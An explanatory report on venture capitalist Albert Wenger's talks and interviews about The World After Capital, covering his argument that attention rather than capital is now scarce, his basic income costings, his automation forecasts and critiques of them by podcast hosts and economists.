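# Albert Wenger's talks and podcast interviews on AI, basic income and The World After Capital

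## Who Albert Wenger is, where he has spoken, and the terms he uses

Albert Wenger is a German-American venture capitalist, a managing partner at Union Square Ventures (USV) in New York and the author of *The World After Capital*. Since about 2015 he has argued in talks and podcast interviews that digital technology is ending the industrial age, much as farming ended the age of foraging. He says people are now short of attention rather than machines, buildings and roads. He wants societies to welcome automation and to pay everyone a basic income, a regular sum with no work requirement. He also wants people to have software that acts for them in dealing with large online services.

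### Career

Wenger studied economics and computer science at Harvard and earned a PhD in information technology at MIT, according to Edge's short biography, *Albert Wenger*. He finished the doctorate in 1999 while running W3Health, a company he had started about two years earlier. Doing both "wasn't great for either", he told Ritholtz in a September 2022 episode of Bloomberg's Masters in Business, transcribed in *MiB*. The company failed, and Wenger concluded that he would never be a good operator but might make a decent investor.

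His best-known job before investing was at del.icio.us, a site for saving, tagging and sharing web bookmarks. Joshua Schachter started it as a side project while working full time at Morgan Stanley. USV invested, and Wenger became president of a team of fewer than ten people. Yahoo bought the site in 2005, according to Epicenter's *Albert Wenger*, the notes to a podcast on cryptocurrency. Wenger says he refused so many of Yahoo's terms that it wanted the whole team except him. That suited him, since he did not want to move west and now had some money to invest. He invested early in Etsy, the craft marketplace, after its founder had failed to raise money on the West Coast, and then brought USV in. He also backed the blogging site Tumblr. He became a general partner with USV's 2008 fund and later led its first investment in Twilio, whose software lets other companies' apps make calls and send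 texts.

USV invests according to a written thesis, which has developed alongside the book. The first version favoured large networks of engaged users, such as Twitter and Tumblr. The version Wenger described in 2022 was about widening access to knowledge, capital and well-being. When Ritholtz said this sounded a lot like the book, Wenger agreed that there was "a strong relationship". His talks therefore partly describe a future he has invested in.

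### How the book grew

Wenger was giving talks before he wrote the book. He told the economist Rob Johnson in *The World After Capital*, a podcast from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), that he had been speaking about some large shift without quite being able to say what it was. Then, while walking down Market Street in San Francisco, he came to see it as a change on the scale of the move from foraging to farming, or from farming to industry.

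Wenger put a rough draft of *The World After Capital* online on 11 April 2016 and asked for comments in *My Book* (2016), a post on his blog Continuations. Readers could follow his revisions on GitHub, a site where programmers track changes to code, but Wenger kept the final say over the text. A Creative Commons licence let others share it freely. His partner Fred Wilson, in a post on AVC also titled *The World After Capital*, described a decade of writing in public, with alpha and beta versions like those of software.

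Wenger's book was nearly finished by 29 August 2021, according to Continuations' *The World After Capital* (2021). The print edition came out that December. Wenger wrote in Continuations' *The World After Capital Print Edition* (2021) that he published it himself because every publisher he had approached disliked the free online version, the licence, the lack of a subtitle and the back cover without blurbs. Audio, Kindle and paperback editions were on sale by December 2023. He narrated the audiobook himself, partly to see how the text had held up, and wrote in Continuations' *The World After Capital* (2023) that it "had become more relevant".

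Anything he said about the book before the end of 2021 therefore concerned a draft, and an interviewer in 2016 may have questioned him about a passage he later rewrote.

### From digital abundance to attention, climate and AI

Wenger's TEDxNewYork talk is the earliest of his talks to survive as a full transcript. It built on a talk at Techonomy Detroit, where he had proposed a basic income and a "right to an API key", meaning a right to connect one's own software to an online service. In New York he renamed the second idea the right to be represented by a bot, as he explained in Continuations' *TEDxNewYork*. The talk's date is a little uncertain. Coelho (2015), in *Albert Wenger, "A BIG idea, a bot idea"*, shared the video on the Basic Income Earth Network's site on 30 January 2015. Wilson wrote that April, in AVC's *Video Of The Week*, that Wenger had spoken "earlier this year", which suggests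 January, but Wilson had only just come across the video, and the talk may be somewhat older. Wilson also wrote that he had gone from dismissing the ideas to being sceptical of them to supporting trying them out.

In New York, Wenger spoke about digital abundance. He argued in Continuations' *BIG and BOT Policy Proposals (Transcript)* that one more view of a cat video costs Google next to nothing, and he projected that this zero marginal cost would lead to free learning, medical knowledge and music. He talked about giving people time but did not yet identify attention as the scarce resource. He already saw AI as the force behind automation, and he expected driverless vehicles and document-reading software to take over some of the work of about four million American drivers and a million people in the legal professions.

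Basic income remained central to Wenger's talks and interviews through 2016. He argued for it at DLD, a technology conference in Munich, in a talk that Wilson posted in AVC's *Video Of The Week* (2016). In *Venture Capitalist Albert Wenger on Basic Income and World After Capital*, an episode of the podcast Singularity.FM, he and Danaylov (2016) discussed the Swiss referendum on basic income and how to pay for such a policy. In July he discussed basic income and personal bots in 20VC's *USV's Albert Wenger on Automation Replacing Humans, The Universal Basic Income* (2016).

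By December of that year, attention had become a leading theme for Wenger. In New America's *Shift Commission Candid Conversations* (2016), an interview for a commission on the future of work, he called it humanity's "binding constraint" and asked whether people were working out how to make advertisements run better or how to fight climate change. He complained that governments were planning for the future of work when they should want "a future without work". When asked what governments should measure, he mentioned research by Erik Brynjolfsson, his thesis adviser at MIT, on the value people get from free online services. He then said that vision was lacking more than measurement.

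Some of the interviews also covered cryptocurrency and climate. The timestamps for Invest Like The Best's *World After Capital* episode show about twenty minutes on cryptocurrency and blockchains before the host reached basic income. By 2022, much of the conversation was about climate. Wenger told Ritholtz that the United States should spend roughly half its GDP on the climate crisis for several years, as it had on the Second World War, and that none of the money investors had made would matter if the effort failed. USV had by then raised a $160 million climate fund.

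Since then AI has become more prominent, though the evidence for this is thinner. Eric Newcomer, introducing Newcomer's *The World After Capital (with Albert Wenger)*, thought that advances in AI were making Wenger's outlook more compelling, but the episode's announced subjects were basic income and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. According to the notes to Big Technology Podcast's *Will AI Really Take Our Jobs?* (2024), the journalist doubted that AI would destroy many jobs and Wenger, the investor, insisted that it would, a reversal of the usual roles. Bi (2025), in *Transcript of Interview with USV's Albert Wenger*, promised listeners "radical proposals" for the upheavals ahead and noted that Wenger now blames companies like Twitter, an early USV investment, for distracting people from them.

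After the release of ChatGPT, most hosts wanted to talk about AI. For Wenger, this was more a return to the automation argument of his TEDx talk than a new interest. His firm, USV, continued the discussion in its March 2026 essay *Modeling The AGI Economy*, which addresses the dispute over how artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) would affect the distribution of wealth.

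### The main appearances

The fullest records of Wenger's talks and interviews are from his TEDx talk and from 2022. His hosts have been most interested in AI since 2024, but the record for those years is audio with little free text. The latest interview in the table is from November 2025.

| Date | Occasion and host | Main subjects | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online by 30 January 2015 | TEDxNewYork talk, Continuations | Digital abundance, basic income, bots | Full transcript and video |
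| January 2016 (posted) | DLD talk, AVC | Basic income | Video |
| 17 June 2016 | Singularity.FM, Danaylov | The ages of history, patents and copyright, basic income | Recording and topic list |
| 10 July 2016 | 20VC, Harry Stebbings | Automation, basic income, personal bots | Recording and episode notes |
| 12 December 2016 | Shift Commission, New America | Attention, work, AI | Written interview and audio |
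| 9 August 2022 | Economics & Beyond, INET, Rob Johnson | Origin of the book, the two loops, the three freedoms | Full transcript |
| September 2022 | Masters in Business, Ritholtz | Career, attention, climate | Full transcript |
| 22 September 2022 | Capitalisn't, Bethany McLean and Luigi Zingales | Limits of markets, basic income, patents | Full transcript |
| Undated, after March 2023 | Newcomer | Basic income, Silicon Valley Bank | Recording and notes |
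| 10 January 2024 | Big Technology Podcast, Alex Kantrowitz | AI and job loss | Recording and episode notes |
| 24 August 2025 | SPRIND podcast, Thomas Ramge | The book, venture capital, his path to New York | German audio and short notes |
| 23 November 2025 | Bi | History and the economy | Transcript for subscribers, free introduction |
| Undated | Invest Like The Best, Patrick O'Shaughnessy | Cryptocurrency, scarcity, attention | Recording, timestamps, transcript for registered users |
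| Undated | Epicenter, Brian Fabian Crain and Friederike Ernst | How scarcity shifts between ages | Recording and episode notes |

Capitalisn't is a podcast about what works and what fails in capitalism. In Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2022), the economist Zingales, one of the hosts, pressed Wenger harder than most interviewers have. SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, promoted its episode by asking why a venture capitalist writes books (SPRIND, 2025).

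### The terms

Wenger uses "capital" to mean physical capital, such as machines, buildings, roads and railways. The term includes a car factory but not the money in a venture fund. This distinction is easy to miss in conversation. When he told Ritholtz that the world had plenty of physical capital to address the climate crisis, Ritholtz asked him how much it was in dollars.

Wenger has changed his definition of scarcity. In the TEDx talk, he called a thing scarce if getting more of it cost extra. He later called a thing scarce if the lack of it keeps people from meeting their needs, whatever its price. Bread always costs something, but in a town where everyone can eat their fill, it is not scarce in the later sense. The change matters to his book's title, The World After Capital, which would make no sense under the first definition because factories and railways still cost money and capital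 would therefore still be scarce.

Wenger likes to say that attention is to time as velocity is to speed. Velocity is speed with a direction, and attention is time together with what a mind is doing in it. Someone who spends two hours scrolling through Twitter uses their attention very differently from someone who spends the same two hours on a climate technology.

Wenger divides history into a forager, an agrarian and an industrial age, and calls the one he expects next the Knowledge Age. He associates the industrial age with the "job loop", in which people work for wages and spend them on things made by other people who work for wages, as when a car worker pays a barber who is saving for a car. He associates the Knowledge Age with the "knowledge loop", in which people learn something, use it to create something and share the result, from which others learn. For example, someone might work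 out how to mend a kitchen sink and post a video about it. His definition of knowledge includes art and music.

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no work requirement or means test. Wenger called it a Basic Income Guarantee in his early talks. People could live on it and play the guitar all day, or take a job and keep both incomes. It provides economic freedom, the first of what he calls the three freedoms. Informational freedom is control over one's own computing. Phone owners would have more of it than they do today if they could run a program that hid everything on Twitter except the topics they chose. Psychological freedom is control over one's own attention, such as noticing the urge to answer an infuriating post and letting it pass. He described psychological freedom more broadly to Johnson, as letting go of what the culture has taught people about where their worth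 comes from.

### An investor who wants markets to take up less of life

Wenger is a technology investor who argues that markets should take up less of people's lives. "I'm not an anti-capitalist," he told Ritholtz, and he also rejected the degrowth label. He would keep markets for the things they do well, but he wants paid work and buying and selling to absorb perhaps 30 per cent of human attention instead of nearly all of it. On Capitalisn't he put the target at 20 to 30 per cent. The rest would go to things he thinks can't have a price, such as basic science, friendship or watching the sky for asteroids.

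People have found the combination odd from the start. Under Wilson's post of the DLD talk, a reader asked how Wenger could believe in both markets and a basic income. Zingales asked how he could oppose patents and remain a venture capitalist. Wenger replied that he wanted to make patents harder to get, not abolish them, and to fund more research through prizes, on condition that the results become free for anyone to use.

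His work as an early-stage investor gives reasons both to trust him and to be cautious. He has seen new technologies early and up close, and he now criticises a kind of business that his own firm helped to fund, the network that depends on its users' engagement. But some of what he proposes would suit an early-stage investor very well. Giving people their own software for dealing with Facebook or Uber would make it easier for young companies to take users from established ones, and USV invests in young companies.

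## Why he says attention, and no longer capital, is scarce

Wenger bases his argument on the economic idea of a binding constraint, the one limit that stops people from doing more while their other resources sit partly idle. A farmer with ten tractors and one small field gains nothing from an eleventh tractor, because land is the binding constraint. Wenger applies this idea to humanity as a whole. He says that a large technological change occasionally replaces one binding constraint with another, and people then have to reorganise almost everything about how they live.

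### Food, land, machines, attention

Wenger went through the sequence in a March 2021 podcast interview, Pod of Jake's *#50*. Foragers had to find enough food, move on or starve. About 10,000 years ago people learned to plant seeds, irrigate and domesticate animals, and from then on a society's prospects depended on how much arable land it had. Steam, electricity, chemistry and mining followed a few hundred years ago. Fertiliser made each field yield far more, so the limit became how fast people could produce physical capital such as fertiliser, tractors, roads and buildings. Wenger thinks people can now produce these so quickly that capital no longer holds humanity back, and that they instead lack attention to the right problems.

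The earlier shifts were violent. Farming societies largely wiped out the foragers, he told INET, and the industrial age arrived through revolutions and two world wars. In *Albert Wenger, Union Square Ventures*, Ritholtz asked what violence the next transition might bring, and Wenger named the climate crisis as the leading candidate.

Wenger thinks zero marginal cost and the universality of computation make digital technology more than another useful invention. Universality means that a single kind of machine can carry out any procedure that someone can write as a program, so a computer can both read an X-ray and find the right insurance form.

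The host of Pod of Jake asked Wenger whether it was a coincidence that technology demanding better use of attention had arrived just as there was enough capital to meet basic needs, or whether one had caused the other. Wenger called it a great question, then talked about Texas without connecting the two developments. The question matters because his earlier transitions follow a pattern that this one doesn't. Farming eased the shortage of food, and industry eased the shortage of land, but Wenger credits markets and industry, more than computers, with making capital plentiful. He presents digital technology mainly as a source of distraction and a way of freeing people from paid work. Capital might still be sufficient, whatever made it so, but the history of foragers and farmers is then weaker evidence for a shift in scarcity from capital to attention.

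His direct evidence is how fast things can be built. Tesla built its "gigafactories" fast enough to surprise the older carmakers, and China built a couple of hospitals within days early in the pandemic. Talking to Ritholtz, he also cited Ford's Willow Run plant, which at its peak in the Second World War finished a four-engined Liberator bomber every hour. He said nuclear power stations take so long only because countries build them in peacetime mode.

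This is good evidence that a rich country can build one thing quickly once it decides to, but weaker evidence that it could build everything it wants at once. Wenger noted that car production fell during the war so that factories could make weapons, which means capital was scarce in the ordinary economic sense. He can reply that people needed the bombers and only wanted the cars, since his definition of scarcity counts only unmet needs. But then "enough capital" means enough for a society that is willing to give up many other things.

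### The Texas blackout

Wenger's most detailed example was the Texas power crisis of February 2021, which was still unfolding when he discussed it on Pod of Jake. Extreme cold had knocked out much of the state's electricity supply, and people died. Their unmet need was to keep their bodies warm. America and Texas had the capital to provide electricity, he said, but people had not directed their attention to whether the grid could cope with such weather and what it would take to prepare it. By the time the cold came it was too late, as it is for a student who arrives at an exam without having studied.

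The exam comparison shows why Wenger thinks attention is fundamentally scarce. People can build a missing factory next year, but they can't go back and spend last year's attention on something else.

Still, what went wrong in Texas looks more like a failure of incentives than of attention. Some people had thought about the problem, since federal regulators recommended after a freeze in February 2011 that Texas power companies protect their plants against the cold. But the companies had little reason to spend money on a freeze that might not return for a decade, and the state did not require them to. Wenger could accept this, because he also holds that markets give people little reason to prepare for rare disasters, but it makes Texas a better example of that claim than of scarce attention.

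### Why he thinks prices cannot direct attention

Wenger accepts that markets allocate capital well. He said in Literary Hub's *Albert Wenger on a World After Capital* (2020) that the world tried both planned and market economies after the Second World War, and that the market economies proved much better at turning money into useful physical capital. He thinks it is a mistake to rely on markets to allocate attention as well.

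Wenger argues that markets neglect some problems because a price needs buyers and sellers. Large asteroids hit the earth millions of years apart, so there is no market in watching for them. Nobody knows whether a given piece of basic physics will lead anywhere, and he and his wife, Susan Danziger, fund some at Oxford that he thinks the market never would. He calls a person's search for purpose "a market of one". In a draft section of the book, posted on Continuations, he also listed containing the next avian flu as a neglected problem. The labour market draws people away from such problems. He told the podcast's host, Andrew Keen, that more physicists work on Wall Street than on nuclear fusion.

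The climate is a harder case for his argument. In Thought Economics' *Albert Wenger on The World After Capital*, he distinguished markets that are missing but could be created from markets that nobody could create. He put the climate in the second group because many of the people with most at stake have not been born, so governments have to act directly. But one of the actions he proposed was a carbon price of $200 a tonne, with the money returned to people so that small emitters come out ahead. A price can apparently direct attention to the climate if a government sets it. His claim that no price can exist is much more convincing for a sense of purpose.

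He also told INET that markets have been so successful that the problems left over are the ones markets cannot solve. That would follow if markets had already solved everything they could. But in the same conversation he complained that many of today's markets are highly concentrated and work badly, so some of the leftover problems may need better markets instead of fewer.

Wenger likes to use mathematics as an example of progress without prices. Nobody can patent a theorem, and mathematicians work largely for the recognition of their peers and a few prizes, yet they have produced an extraordinary amount in recent decades. The example is good, but most mathematicians draw a university salary, so somebody still pays for their attention without putting a price on each result.

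Attention does have one price, the one advertisers pay. On the podcast Capitalisn't, in the episode transcribed as Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalism in Our Attention Economy* (2022), Wenger described advertising as the resale of attention. Platforms earn more the longer people stay, so their engineers tune the software for engagement, and outrage often keeps people clicking. The price reflects what advertisers hope to gain from people's attention, regardless of what that time is worth to the people themselves.

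Wenger may blame advertising too much. He told Ritholtz that a subscription service such as Netflix has interests closer to its customers' because it has to keep them satisfied over the long term. But on Pod of Jake he had listed Netflix, along with social media, among the distractions of the digital age, which suggests that people also lose hours to services they pay for.

### Shrinking the market, and training the mind

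Wenger models his target for markets, 20 to 30 per cent of human attention, on what happened to farming. By his estimate, agriculture once took up more than 80 per cent of human attention and now takes up less than 10 per cent in developed economies, yet people still eat food from farms. He thinks markets could shrink in the same way and still supply what people buy.

The comparison makes the goal easier to imagine but helps less with how to reach it. People left the land largely because of market forces, as machines replaced their labour and factories offered wages. Nobody will pay people for friendship or for thinking about their purpose, which is one reason Wenger's plan depends on a basic income.

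Wenger recommends mindfulness to individuals as a route to psychological freedom. He says human brains evolved in a world where seeing a cat meant there was a cat, but now anyone can scroll through endless cat pictures. He compares this with sugar, saying that people evolved to like sweetness when it was rare and companies now profit from adding it to everything. A practice such as yoga, running or conscious breathing, which he uses himself, helps a person notice an emotion before it takes over. He wants schools to encourage mindfulness, and it was his main advice to new graduates when Ritholtz asked.

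Wenger offered no evidence in these conversations that breathing exercises can counter distracting software that whole companies work to improve, and he doesn't expect them to do so alone. A basic income would give people more time to resist distraction, and controlling the software on their phones would reduce the distractions they face.

### Zingales's three problems

Luigi Zingales agreed that markets allocate attention badly, but he thought Wenger was treating three different problems as one. The first is that markets produce too little knowledge because it is a public good, which people can use without paying for it or using it up. The second is that some events are so hard to forecast that market prices are no guide to them. The third is that people may spend too little time with their children or friends. Zingales would not call this last problem a market failure. He said people know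 their own lives and control their own time, so they are responsible if they get the balance wrong.

To illustrate the trouble with forecasts, he described a student's dissertation on whether share prices reflected the risk of nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, shares in companies headquartered in the likeliest target cities fell further than others, so investors had ranked the dangers sensibly. But Zingales remembered the market as a whole falling by only 2 or 3 per cent, although the world had come very close to nuclear war.

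Zingales blamed forecasting error, but investors may instead have judged the risk correctly and seen little reason to sell, since after a nuclear war they might have nobody to collect from and nothing to buy. If so, the study supports Wenger's argument, because share prices could not have reflected the danger however good the forecasts were.

Wenger answered only the charge of individual failure. He replied that people are not in control of their time "in any meaningful fashion" because the systems they face online are built to take as much of their attention as possible. This is a fair answer about an evening lost to YouTube, but it does not explain why someone stays late at the office or never calls a friend. People also neglected their families long before online feeds existed. He did not address the other two distinctions, though they affect which remedies would work. Prizes and public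 research money can produce more knowledge, but they would not help a father who works every weekend.

The journalist Bethany McLean, Zingales's co-host, wondered whether advertising works because it preys on the worst in human nature, which no new system would change. Wenger thought she was being too negative and pointed to his three freedoms.

Zingales then said that sharing used to be the bottleneck in the knowledge loop, but now that anyone can share anything, people face a flood of unfiltered material. He asked who would filter it. Wenger answered that human curators, with machines extending their choices, could easily build excellent filters. But companies built their filters to make money, he said, and YouTube had no economic incentive to highlight its best mathematics videos.

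His own experience suggests otherwise. He had said on Pod of Jake that YouTube offered him more mathematics videos because he watched so many from the channel Numberphile. Software tuned for engagement will apparently supply mathematics to people who already like it, though it may do much less for people who have yet to discover that they like it.

Zingales complained instead that he would gladly pay someone to filter Twitter or Facebook for him, but the companies prevent it. Wenger agreed at once and turned to his proposals for opening up the platforms. But if Zingales wants to buy a filter and others would like to sell him one, the companies are blocking a market, which is a much more ordinary problem than a market that cannot exist.

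### Who owns the capital

After Wenger left the recording, the hosts turned to his claim that the world has enough capital. McLean thought he played down money. She said financial capital has to come first because it pays for the factories and hospitals, and whoever controls it will control what gets built. If few people control it, she argued, there will not be enough for everyone. She was unimpressed by the book's example of sailors caught in a storm on a Spanish galleon full of gold, who would have done better with a stronger ship or more knowledge. She did not think it settled what money is for, though it might be good advice for a storm.

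Zingales likened the claim to saying that the world has enough land to feed everybody, which is true but no comfort to a starving child in Biafra. He also doubted that there was enough physical capital to give everyone health care into a long old age. In Wenger's defence, Zingales thought the book was mainly trying to build the political will to tackle large problems, which neither kind of capital could replace.

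Wenger could not answer these objections on the programme, but he had faced a similar one two years earlier, when Keen told him to try his theory on a single mother struggling to feed her children. In the Literary Hub interview, Wenger conceded that the distribution of income and wealth was a huge problem and called for a basic income. He said he meant that capital was sufficient for humanity in aggregate, not for each individual. He described financial capital as an intermediate step towards physical capital, since nobody eats dollar bills. His reply accepts Zingales's point about distribution but does not address McLean's concern about who has access to financial capital.

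He came closer to her concern when he criticised central banks in Thought Economics. He argued that the money they had created since the financial crisis had widened inequality, because a wealthy person like himself could get a third or fourth mortgage while someone else had no home. He thought that giving money directly to people would have required creating much less. Here he accepts that access to finance decides who gets the houses.

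Wenger's talks and interviews contain less about health care. When INET's Rob Johnson asked him about it, Wenger praised apps that widen access, criticised the pursuit of profit and said that researchers still understand nutrition very poorly. They did not discuss whether the world has enough hospitals and scanners for everyone.

The distinction between total supply and distribution also complicates his claim that attention is scarce. Eight billion people have a great deal of attention between them, and his complaint about physicists on Wall Street is that it goes to the wrong places. If bad distribution does not make capital scarce, it is not obvious why it should make attention scarce. His best answer, from the Texas example, is that people can build more capital when they need it, but nobody can add hours to a day or recover the ones already spent.

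### The AI building boom

The construction of data centres for AI is the largest recent test of whether capital has stopped being scarce. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and were forecast to spend about twice that in 2026. It warns that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. They are also drawing in outside money. In August Fortune (2026) described an effort by the chipmaker Nvidia and several Wall Street firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, and a $200 billion financing deal, arranged by Google, for the chips and data centres of the AI company Anthropic.

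Even that much money does not remove the physical limits. A July article in Fortune (2026) argued that AI moves scarcity around instead of ending it. According to the International Energy Agency, bottlenecks were already holding back its more aggressive growth scenarios. Direct water use by American data centres was on course to at least double by 2028, with many new sites in places already short of water. The article said attention was scarce too, because when every company can generate the same offer, the advantage goes to whoever controls where customers look.

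Wenger could say that the data-centre boom supports his view. Investors found hundreds of billions of dollars for it within a few years, which suggests that money and machines become available quickly once enough powerful people care about something, and he would ask why they do not care as much about the climate. He could add that people do not need chatbots to survive. But McLean's objection also looks stronger than it did in 2022, because a small group of companies and financiers is deciding what all this capital will be used for.

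His known comments on the boom concern energy. In *The AI Metric*, a post on Continuations, he argued that cheaper electricity makes more uses of AI profitable and so raises GDP. He thought this was bad for Europe, especially his native Germany, and that the American government was needlessly handicapping its own country. According to the blogger Brandon Donnelly, Wenger thinks the measure to watch for nations will be GDP per gigawatt-hour. Power stations are physical capital, so Wenger accepts that a shortage of capital can hold a country back. But he considers the American handicap needless, much as he treated the Texas grid as a problem people could have fixed and did not.

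The closest Wenger comes to a view on the borrowing is a remark he made to Ritholtz in 2022, before the boom. He said that big technological shifts start with bubbles, and gave railways and green technology as examples. Early green investors went in too soon, but he credited them with helping to make solar panels and batteries cheap.

AI raises another problem for Wenger's sequence of scarcities. His strongest reason for calling attention scarce is that nobody can manufacture it. But if AI systems can read every inspection report on a power grid and identify the plants that would fail in a freeze, people can manufacture something close to attention from chips and electricity, and physical capital may become the limit again. The title of one of his Continuations posts, "Abundant Artificial Attention?", raises this question. In Texas, though, regulators had identified the danger ten years before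 the blackout, and even if an AI system had repeated their warning, someone would still have had to pay for the insulation.

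## Automation, jobs and basic income

In his TEDx talk, Wenger proposed reversing the usual order of work and pay. The government would first pay everyone over about 16 enough for food, clothing and shelter, and people would then choose what to work on. People who lost their jobs could still afford these basics, so a society could welcome automation for the time it frees.

Wenger thought people could use that time to make things like lessons and songs, which cost almost nothing to share online but take weeks to create. With a basic income, more people could afford to do this work and more could support it through crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter, so fewer creators would need paywalls. He said a higher minimum wage would help people who have jobs, but they would still need the job and would have no more time. He also valued basic income as a way for people to leave an abusive employer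 or partner.

### "When", not "if"

Wenger told the TEDx audience that machines would take over some of the jobs of America's four million drivers and million legal workers, and that the only question was "when". In December 2016 he told New America that the breakthrough in self-driving cars had done more than any other event to show people that "this time really could be different".

Ten years later, most of the jobs remain even though many of the machines are in use. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, and language models draft contracts. Yet the United States still has more than two million heavy-truck drivers and more than 800,000 lawyers. This doesn't refute Wenger's forecast, because he gave no date, but the lack of a date also makes the forecast very hard to disprove.

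Wenger explained his reasoning on Pod of Jake in 2021. He said people will never run out of interesting things to do, from caring for children to exploring outer space, but that doesn't mean anyone will pay them to do those things. He recalled the economist Wassily Leontief's remark that horses once did all sorts of work and then machines replaced them. Wenger argued that much human work is computation, such as a radiologist searching an image for a fracture, and that computers will eventually do it. He made an exception for jobs where customers want a human, such as a musician at a live concert or a waiter who has tasted the food.

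The comparison with horses is incomplete because horses never bought anything, so cheaper transport created no new demand for them. People who save money on machine-made goods spend it elsewhere, and some of that spending pays other people. The economist Ben Jones drew this lesson from the combine harvester in a podcast described by the Kellogg School of Management (2026): farming came to need far less labour, food became abundant, and workers moved into other industries, "not without some pain".

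In a 2019 speech at New York University, which Union Square Ventures posted as *Universal Basic Income*, Wenger noted that agriculture's share of American jobs had fallen from 90 per cent in 1780 to below 3 per cent. He thought it showed "a lack of imagination" to conclude that people should once again swap old jobs for new ones, when paid work could shrink as farming did. But this is an argument about what people should want, and someone could agree with it and still expect employers to keep hiring.

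Wenger also said on Pod of Jake that mass automation does not need AGI, since nobody needs a customer-service bot to discuss love or God. This is convincing for single tasks, but most jobs combine many. A radiologist reads scans but also advises other doctors, carries out procedures and answers for mistakes. Hospitals still employ radiologists, although Wenger called the machines "already incredibly strong" in 2021. When software speeds up one part of a job, the parts that only people can do may become the bottleneck, and people who can do them may become more valuable. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, Jones advises looking for these bottlenecks. Software that could do every part of most jobs would be much closer to AGI, so AGI matters more to the forecast of mass job loss than Wenger allowed.

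Wenger defended the forecast in his January 2024 debate with Alex Kantrowitz on Big Technology Podcast. Employment figures could not have settled the argument then and may not for some time. Jed Kolko said in EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026) that a technology's large effects can take years or even decades to appear, because businesses have to rebuild their operations around it and some of the people deciding may be putting their own jobs at risk. The labour economist Edwards said in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* that job losses from technology are hard to see as they happen and hard to attribute even afterwards. Both points count against Wenger's certainty, but they also make steady employment today weak evidence against his forecast.

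### Paying for it

In the TEDx talk, Wenger answered the cost objection by arguing that a basic income would need much less money than people think, because prices would fall. Durable goods had been getting cheaper in the United States since the mid-1990s. Education and health care had become more expensive, but he expected a basic income to lower their costs by freeing people to teach, care for others and put free materials online. This reasoning is partly circular, because the payment can be small only if prices fall, and some prices will fall only if the payment is large enough to free people from work.

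He also left out housing, which free online lectures do not make more affordable. He told Pod of Jake that $1,000 a month was not meant for living in Manhattan and that people could share a very small apartment or move somewhere rural. But rents have become a crisis even in Hudson, a city of about 6,000 people in New York State where he later helped fund a pilot. The number of renter households there spending more than half their income on housing rose from 195 in 2011 to 610 in 2021.

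In his 2019 speech, Wenger estimated that paying each adult $1,000 a month, and each child less, would cost about $3.3 trillion a year gross, roughly equal to all federal revenue at the time. The net cost is lower because many people would pay some or all of the money back in tax. Wenger proposed a flat 35 per cent tax on all income from the first dollar, with fewer deductions. Someone earning $20,000 would then receive $12,000 and pay $7,000 in tax, and at earnings of about $34,300 the tax would equal the payment. He put the net cost at $1.5 trillion. Abolishing food stamps and TANF, the main cash welfare programme for poor families, and modifying Social Security would save $500 billion. Taxes on carbon, financial transactions or consumption could cover the remaining $1 trillion.

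The same calculation for today's roughly 270 million American adults, leaving out children, gives a gross cost of about $3.2 trillion. Federal revenue was about $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025. These figures are rough, and the table assumes that the yield of Wenger's flat tax would have grown with GDP, which rose by about 40 per cent between 2019 and 2025, and that the savings on other programmes would not have changed.

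| Trillions of dollars a year | Wenger's 2019 figures | $1,000 a month today | $1,250 a month today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross cost | 3.3 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Taken back by the flat tax | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Saved on other programmes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left to fund | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The plan looks much cheaper at $1,000 mainly because $1,000 now buys less. Prices have risen by more than a quarter since the speech, and a payment that kept up with them would leave about as large a gap as before. On Capitalisn't, according to Chicago Booth Review, Luigi Zingales wondered why everyone proposes a thousand of whatever their currency is, and whether the figure would still be a thousand after high inflation.

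Food stamps and TANF together cost the federal government less than $120 billion a year, so most of the $500 billion in savings would have to come from Social Security. A pensioner whose benefit fell by the amount of the basic income would gain nothing.

Wenger suggested creating money as another way to fund a basic income. Commercial banks now create money when they lend. If the law required them to hold full reserves, the government could instead pay new money straight into citizens' accounts. He thought $500 billion a year would match the recent growth of the money supply, which had not been inflationary. If the government created more than that, he would charge people for holding money, for instance through negative interest rates, to keep prices down.

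After Wenger had left the Capitalisn't recording, Zingales complained that "he wasn't even discussing how to finance it". Wenger hadn't discussed financing in that conversation, but neither host had asked him about it. He had said in the TEDx talk that he would tax high earners and corporations and scrap means-tested programmes, and he went much further in the 2019 speech. But Zingales's main worry was that working people would have to pay a lot more and might work less as a result. The 2019 plan supports the first part of that worry, since a cleaner who now owes no income tax would owe 35 cents on every dollar earned.

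### Would people stop working?

In the TEDx talk, Wenger responded to the fear that people would spend a basic income on drugs and alcohol by citing a World Bank review of 19 studies, which found no evidence of this. The review drew on programmes in Latin America, Africa and Asia, many of them for poor households, so it provides little evidence about a payment to every American. Wenger also said studies showed that people worked only slightly less and spent the extra time with family and friends, teaching their children and caring for their parents.

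Wenger had suggested testing a basic income on 1,000 people in Detroit. He and his wife later helped fund a smaller pilot in Hudson, called HudsonUP. The Spark of Hudson and Humanity Forward's *New Universal Basic Income Pilot Program Set to Launch in Hudson, N.Y* described a $600,000 plan for 20 people. Half the money came from the Spark of Hudson, a learning centre that the couple founded, and half from Humanity Forward, the organisation of former presidential candidate Andrew Yang. The pilot later grew to 128 people. Two larger studies, by the American group OpenResearch and the German Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen ("basic income pilot project"), offer better evidence because they had comparison groups.

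| | HudsonUP | OpenResearch | Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Hudson, New York | Parts of Texas and Illinois | Germany |
| People paid | 128 | 1,000 | 122 |
| Payment | $500 a month for five years | $1,000 a month for three years | €1,200 a month for three years |
| Comparison group | None | 2,000 people on $50 a month | 1,580 people |
| Participants | Adults at or below the area's median income | Aged 21 to 40, household income up to three times the poverty line | Aged 21 to 40, living alone, not unemployed at the start |

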